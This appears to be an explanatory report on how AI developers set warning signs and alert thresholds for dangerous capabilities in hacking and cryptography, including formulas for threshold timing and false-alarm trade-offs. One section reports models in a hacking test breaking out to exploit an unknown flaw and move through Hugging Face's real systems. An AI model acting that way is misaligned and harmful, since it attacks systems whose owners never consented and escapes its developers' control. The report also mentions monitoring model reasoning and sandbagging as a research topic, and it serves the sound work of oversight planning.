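Forecasts of when a gap will close can differ by more than a year, so companies and governments also watch for warning signs. A warning sign is an observation they choose in advance because it would show that a dangerous capability is approaching or has arrived. A useful sign must be specific to the capability and come early enough for people to act. Someone must also be able to see it, and the people involved must agree beforehand on what it would mean and how they would respond.

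A rise in ransom attacks on hospitals is a poor warning sign for the forty-hospital scenario, even though it is the most obvious one, because the harm has already begun by the time anyone counts the attacks. Attacks might also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new gang or a large leak of passwords. Some hospitals may pay the ransom and never report the attack. Even with perfect records, officials could argue for months over whether a 30% rise meant anything.

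A company would do better to watch for a model that can build a working exploit for fully updated remote-access software when testers show it the flaw. Such a model hasn't shown that it can find flaws by itself, so the company probably has some time left. The criminal group lacks this skill, and the company's own testers will see the result. The company can also write down in advance that success on two products, for example, means stricter safeguards for the next model. Without such a rule, people who want to release the next model have a reason to explain the result away.

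### How low an alert threshold must be

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. An alert is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google can base an alert on test results, expert judgement or other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the critical level is and draws up a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards. If the critical level still looks distant, Google may raise the alert threshold. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the threshold.

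Google describes these thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels but gives no figure. An analyst can work one out from the worst case. Suppose a company tests its best model every three months and needs three months to put safeguards in place. In January the model falls just short of the alert threshold, and a day later an improved version passes it. The company finds out in April and has its safeguards ready in July. Progress from the alert to the capability threshold must therefore take more than six months:

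*Time from alert to threshold > testing interval + response time*

If the company measures ability by a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe alert is:

*Alert ÷ threshold = 2<sup>−(testing interval + response time) ÷ doubling time</sup>*

If the horizon doubles every four months, it goes through 1.5 doublings in six months, so an alert meant to give six months' warning must be set at about 35% of the threshold horizon. If it doubles every eight months, the alert can be set at about 59%. For a threshold of 40 hours, these alerts would be at about 14 and 24 hours.

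| Testing interval | Response time | Highest safe alert, 4-month doubling | Highest safe alert, 8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 50% | 71% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 35% | 59% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 21% | 46% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 13% | 35% |

Cutting a month from the testing interval helps as much as cutting it from the response time, and is often easier. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

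Recent response times have been fairly short. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back one large training run until 28 August. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Both companies were strengthening protections they already had, and building new ones could take longer.

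An alert at 35% of the threshold is more than "marginally" below it in ability, though six months may seem marginal in time. Even 35% may be too high, because the formula assumes smooth progress, while companies improve their models in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. A jump of that size would use up the six-month margin. Adding seven months to the margin, with a four-month doubling time, lowers the alert to about 11% of the threshold, or roughly four hours out of 40. An alert that low would go off for many models that are nowhere near dangerous. Testing during training probably protects better against jumps, because the company can catch one before the model is finished.

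### Tripwires and coloured lines

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposes a way to choose the capabilities, called tripwires, that should trigger costly safeguards. As in Anthropic's first policy, a model that reached a tripwire would require stricter safeguards, and the developer would delay the model if they weren't in place. A tripwire is therefore more like a capability threshold than an early warning. A developer that starts building the safeguards only when a model reaches the tripwire will be late, so developers also need an earlier alert threshold.

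Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to be a capability that AI might achieve fairly soon and that had a plausible route to harm. He also required either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. He left out dangers that a developer could remove quickly and cheaply, because the developer can do so as soon as the risk looks plausible.

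Four of Karnofsky's six candidates were helping a non-expert make a basic chemical or biological weapon, helping a state program make an advanced one, automating AI research, and dramatically increasing the number of people persuaded per dollar. The two for hacking were bringing a moderately resourced state up to the level of the best intelligence services and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws. Karnofsky thought the case that hacking could cause very high damage was probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

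Karnofsky paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. In biology, a limit eval might test whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Developers could then design easier-to-run tests of the skills that the limit eval requires, and a model that failed one of these would probably fail the limit eval too. A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show that, so he argued that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

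The Massachusetts laboratory trial was close to the biology test he had in mind, but its results came too late to warn about the models it tested. A limit eval can still help a company check its cheaper tests, but the cheaper tests have to provide most of the early warning.

Shanghai AI Lab uses yellow lines as early warning indicators and red lines as thresholds it considers intolerable.

| Line | What crossing it means | What the developer should do |
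|---|---|---|
| Google's alert threshold | A model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Assess it more closely and plan a response |
| Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line | A concrete threat scenario has become a concern | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Karnofsky's tripwire | Wide release without strong safeguards could be catastrophic | Have the safeguards in place or delay |
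| Shanghai AI Lab's red line | The risk is intolerable | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

When Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most were already in the yellow zone for persuasion. Although those models are long out of date, the persuasion result is still instructive. A warning that is on for nearly every model may justify permanent precautions, but it can't show that the next model is more dangerous than the last.

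### Tests, internal use and events outside

Tests of precursor skills (abilities a model is likely to gain before the dangerous one) usually give the earliest signs. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach its High level, after its scores on hacking puzzles nearly tripled in three months. OpenAI released the first such model in February 2026. It had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025, and rated ChatGPT Agent High the following month. The public had about two months' notice for cybersecurity and one month's for biology, much less than the six months in the calculation above. OpenAI may have known sooner.

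Developers can also watch how models behave during training and everyday work inside the company, which may reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra's reasoning, including during training and evaluation. Google may use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research to judge whether a model has reached Google's thresholds for AI research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than Google does. The same argument would be weak for hacking, because criminals will try things that a company's engineers have no reason to attempt. Outsiders learn of these internal signs only if the company reports them.

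Misuse reports, incidents and criminal markets can show whether attackers are benefiting from AI, but usually only after some harm has happened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expects people to notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. That is plausible for hacking, which many people attempt many times, but it is a dangerous assumption for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare that the first successful one could be a catastrophe.

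Exploit prices might give earlier notice. If exploits for well-protected products get cheaper while sellers offer more of them, they have probably become easier to make. A lower price alone could just mean that demand fell. But a group that uses AI to make its own exploits may never buy or sell any, so its activity wouldn't appear in the market. Counts of newly found flaws are ambiguous too, since they also rise when defenders use AI to search their own code.

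### An alarm that came from an incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning sign that came from an incident, even though it happened during a hacking test. OpenAI was concerned mainly about what the models did outside the test, not about their scores. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models used a previously unknown flaw and moved across another company's systems.

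The incident showed that AI could do this against real systems whose owners had not agreed to a test, which was evidence of a serious ability in everyday conditions. The models had also acted without a malicious user. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and the incident doesn't prove that its ratings were wrong, since one successful break-in falls short of "many hardened" systems.

The break-in also revealed a weakness in OpenAI's own precautions. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but the models in the test environment lacked them. Safeguards that apply only at release can't prevent harm during testing. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

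The incident was a hard warning sign to dismiss, but it came too late for Hugging Face. Nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to one like it, so OpenAI chose its response afterwards. OpenAI later said that the incident and the early results from Astra had each made its work on safeguards more urgent.

OpenAI was sensible to build a test from the incident, because a company can repeat the test on every new model. But the test may become less reliable over time. The break-in was widely publicised, so future models may have been trained on accounts of it and recognise the situation.

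### A capability that the thresholds did not name

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

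None of the thresholds in the three companies' main safety frameworks names this ability.

| Framework | Closest threshold | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical in cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits and new attack strategies against hardened targets |
| Google, April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | High-impact cyberattacks in general |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research in key domains | Energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, as examples |

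OpenAI also lists research categories, which are areas it studies before deciding whether to give them thresholds. In April 2025 the list included nuclear risks and deliberate underperformance on tests, but not cryptography. Anthropic's threshold is broad enough to include cryptography research, but the company said it would evaluate only AI research for now. The closest of Karnofsky's tripwires is the faster discovery of valuable new flaws.

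Google's level would presumably still apply if a model helped someone read protected traffic on a large scale, because Google defines the level broadly, by the harm. But testers working from the phrase "high impact cyber attacks" would probably build tests of software exploits and have no reason to examine the mathematics of encryption.

The companies were testing that ability anyway, and one of them had published a clear precursor sign. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model weakened it in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The model also improved the best attack of its kind on a simplified version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Neither result affected any system in use. A year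 earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Anthropic helped build a set of tests for tracking this ability, so someone could see the warning sign, but interpreting it was harder. The model took a week to find the attack on simplified AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The response time should include delays like this, which may grow as models produce more results than experts can check.

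Nobody had publicly agreed what the next warning sign would mean. Anthropic wrote in July that researchers should consider how to react if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect, and hoped to start that discussion. Just over four months later, the two companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use.

The public warning caused some confusion. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* linked the warning to a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, about a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* mentioned the same research. Readers were left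 wondering why the NSA was promoting standards that AI had apparently just weakened. Three days after the warning, the companies explained that the government had been referring to their unpublished discoveries, which were unrelated to that paper. The government had reason to say little, because a fuller explanation might have helped attackers. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays a similar point from Axios, that it is difficult to warn people without causing panic.

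Cryptography also shows that alert thresholds stop being useful when the response takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, but British guidance gives large organisations until 2035. Suppose an organisation needs three years to switch. With tests every three months and a four-month doubling time, the alert would have to be set at about 0.1% of the threshold, or less than three minutes for a threshold of 40 hours. No one would take such an alert seriously, so the organisation would have to begin before there is any sign of the capability.

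In this case, experts had already spent nearly a decade preparing new standards against a different threat, quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, unless it undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. Weaknesses in a proposed standard are much easier to fix if AI finds them now than if it finds them after everyone has adopted the standard.

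### False alarms and misses

Lowering an alert threshold gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. Acting on a false alarm can delay a useful model and obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI warned users that Astra's extra safety checks might sometimes slow or stop tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Failing to raise an alert can do far more harm, but only if the model really has the capability.

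If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the extra harm from ignoring a real one, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the capability is present exceeds:

*F ÷ (F + M)*

Suppose a false alarm costs $200 million and a miss costs $10 billion. The company should act if the probability that the threat is real is above about 2%. If a miss would cost only $1 billion, it should wait until the probability reaches about 17%. The threshold for an alert should therefore be lower for biological weapons than for most fraud, and lower for a model that anyone can download than for one that the company can withdraw. The company should also act earlier when safeguards are cheaper.

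A warning sign can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. Imagine 200 models, ten of which have a dangerous capability. A test catches nine of the ten but also flags 19 of the 190 safe models, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. If the company gives the 28 flagged models a second, independent test that is equally accurate, about eight dangerous models and two safe ones remain. The company misses one more dangerous model but avoids 17 false alarms. It can reduce the downside of that trade by responding to the first alarm with less disruptive measures, such as more testing and tighter access, and saving long delays for the second.

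Critics of frequent warnings argue that people eventually stop listening. In June 2026, intelligence agencies said of advanced AI attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In December, the NSA called for immediate action. A hospital manager who heard all three warnings and saw no attack might reasonably pay less attention to a fourth warning.

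This concern is a good reason to limit public warnings, but a weak reason to raise the threshold for a company's internal alerts. Internal alerts go to staff whose job is to check them, and the public need not hear about the false ones. OpenAI's warnings have also proved correct by its own standards. It rated models High within about two months of its warnings about biology and hacking, and it confirmed Astra's Critical rating less than four weeks after saying it could not rule that rating out. OpenAI issued both the warnings and the ratings, so this record would be more convincing if outsiders had checked each one.

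Public warnings can also keep people's attention better if they include a specific action. The NSA asked operators to list every place where their systems depend on cryptography and to plan for replacing hardware they can't update. A hospital could start by making the same kind of list, which would be useful even if the weaknesses behind the warning never led to an attack.
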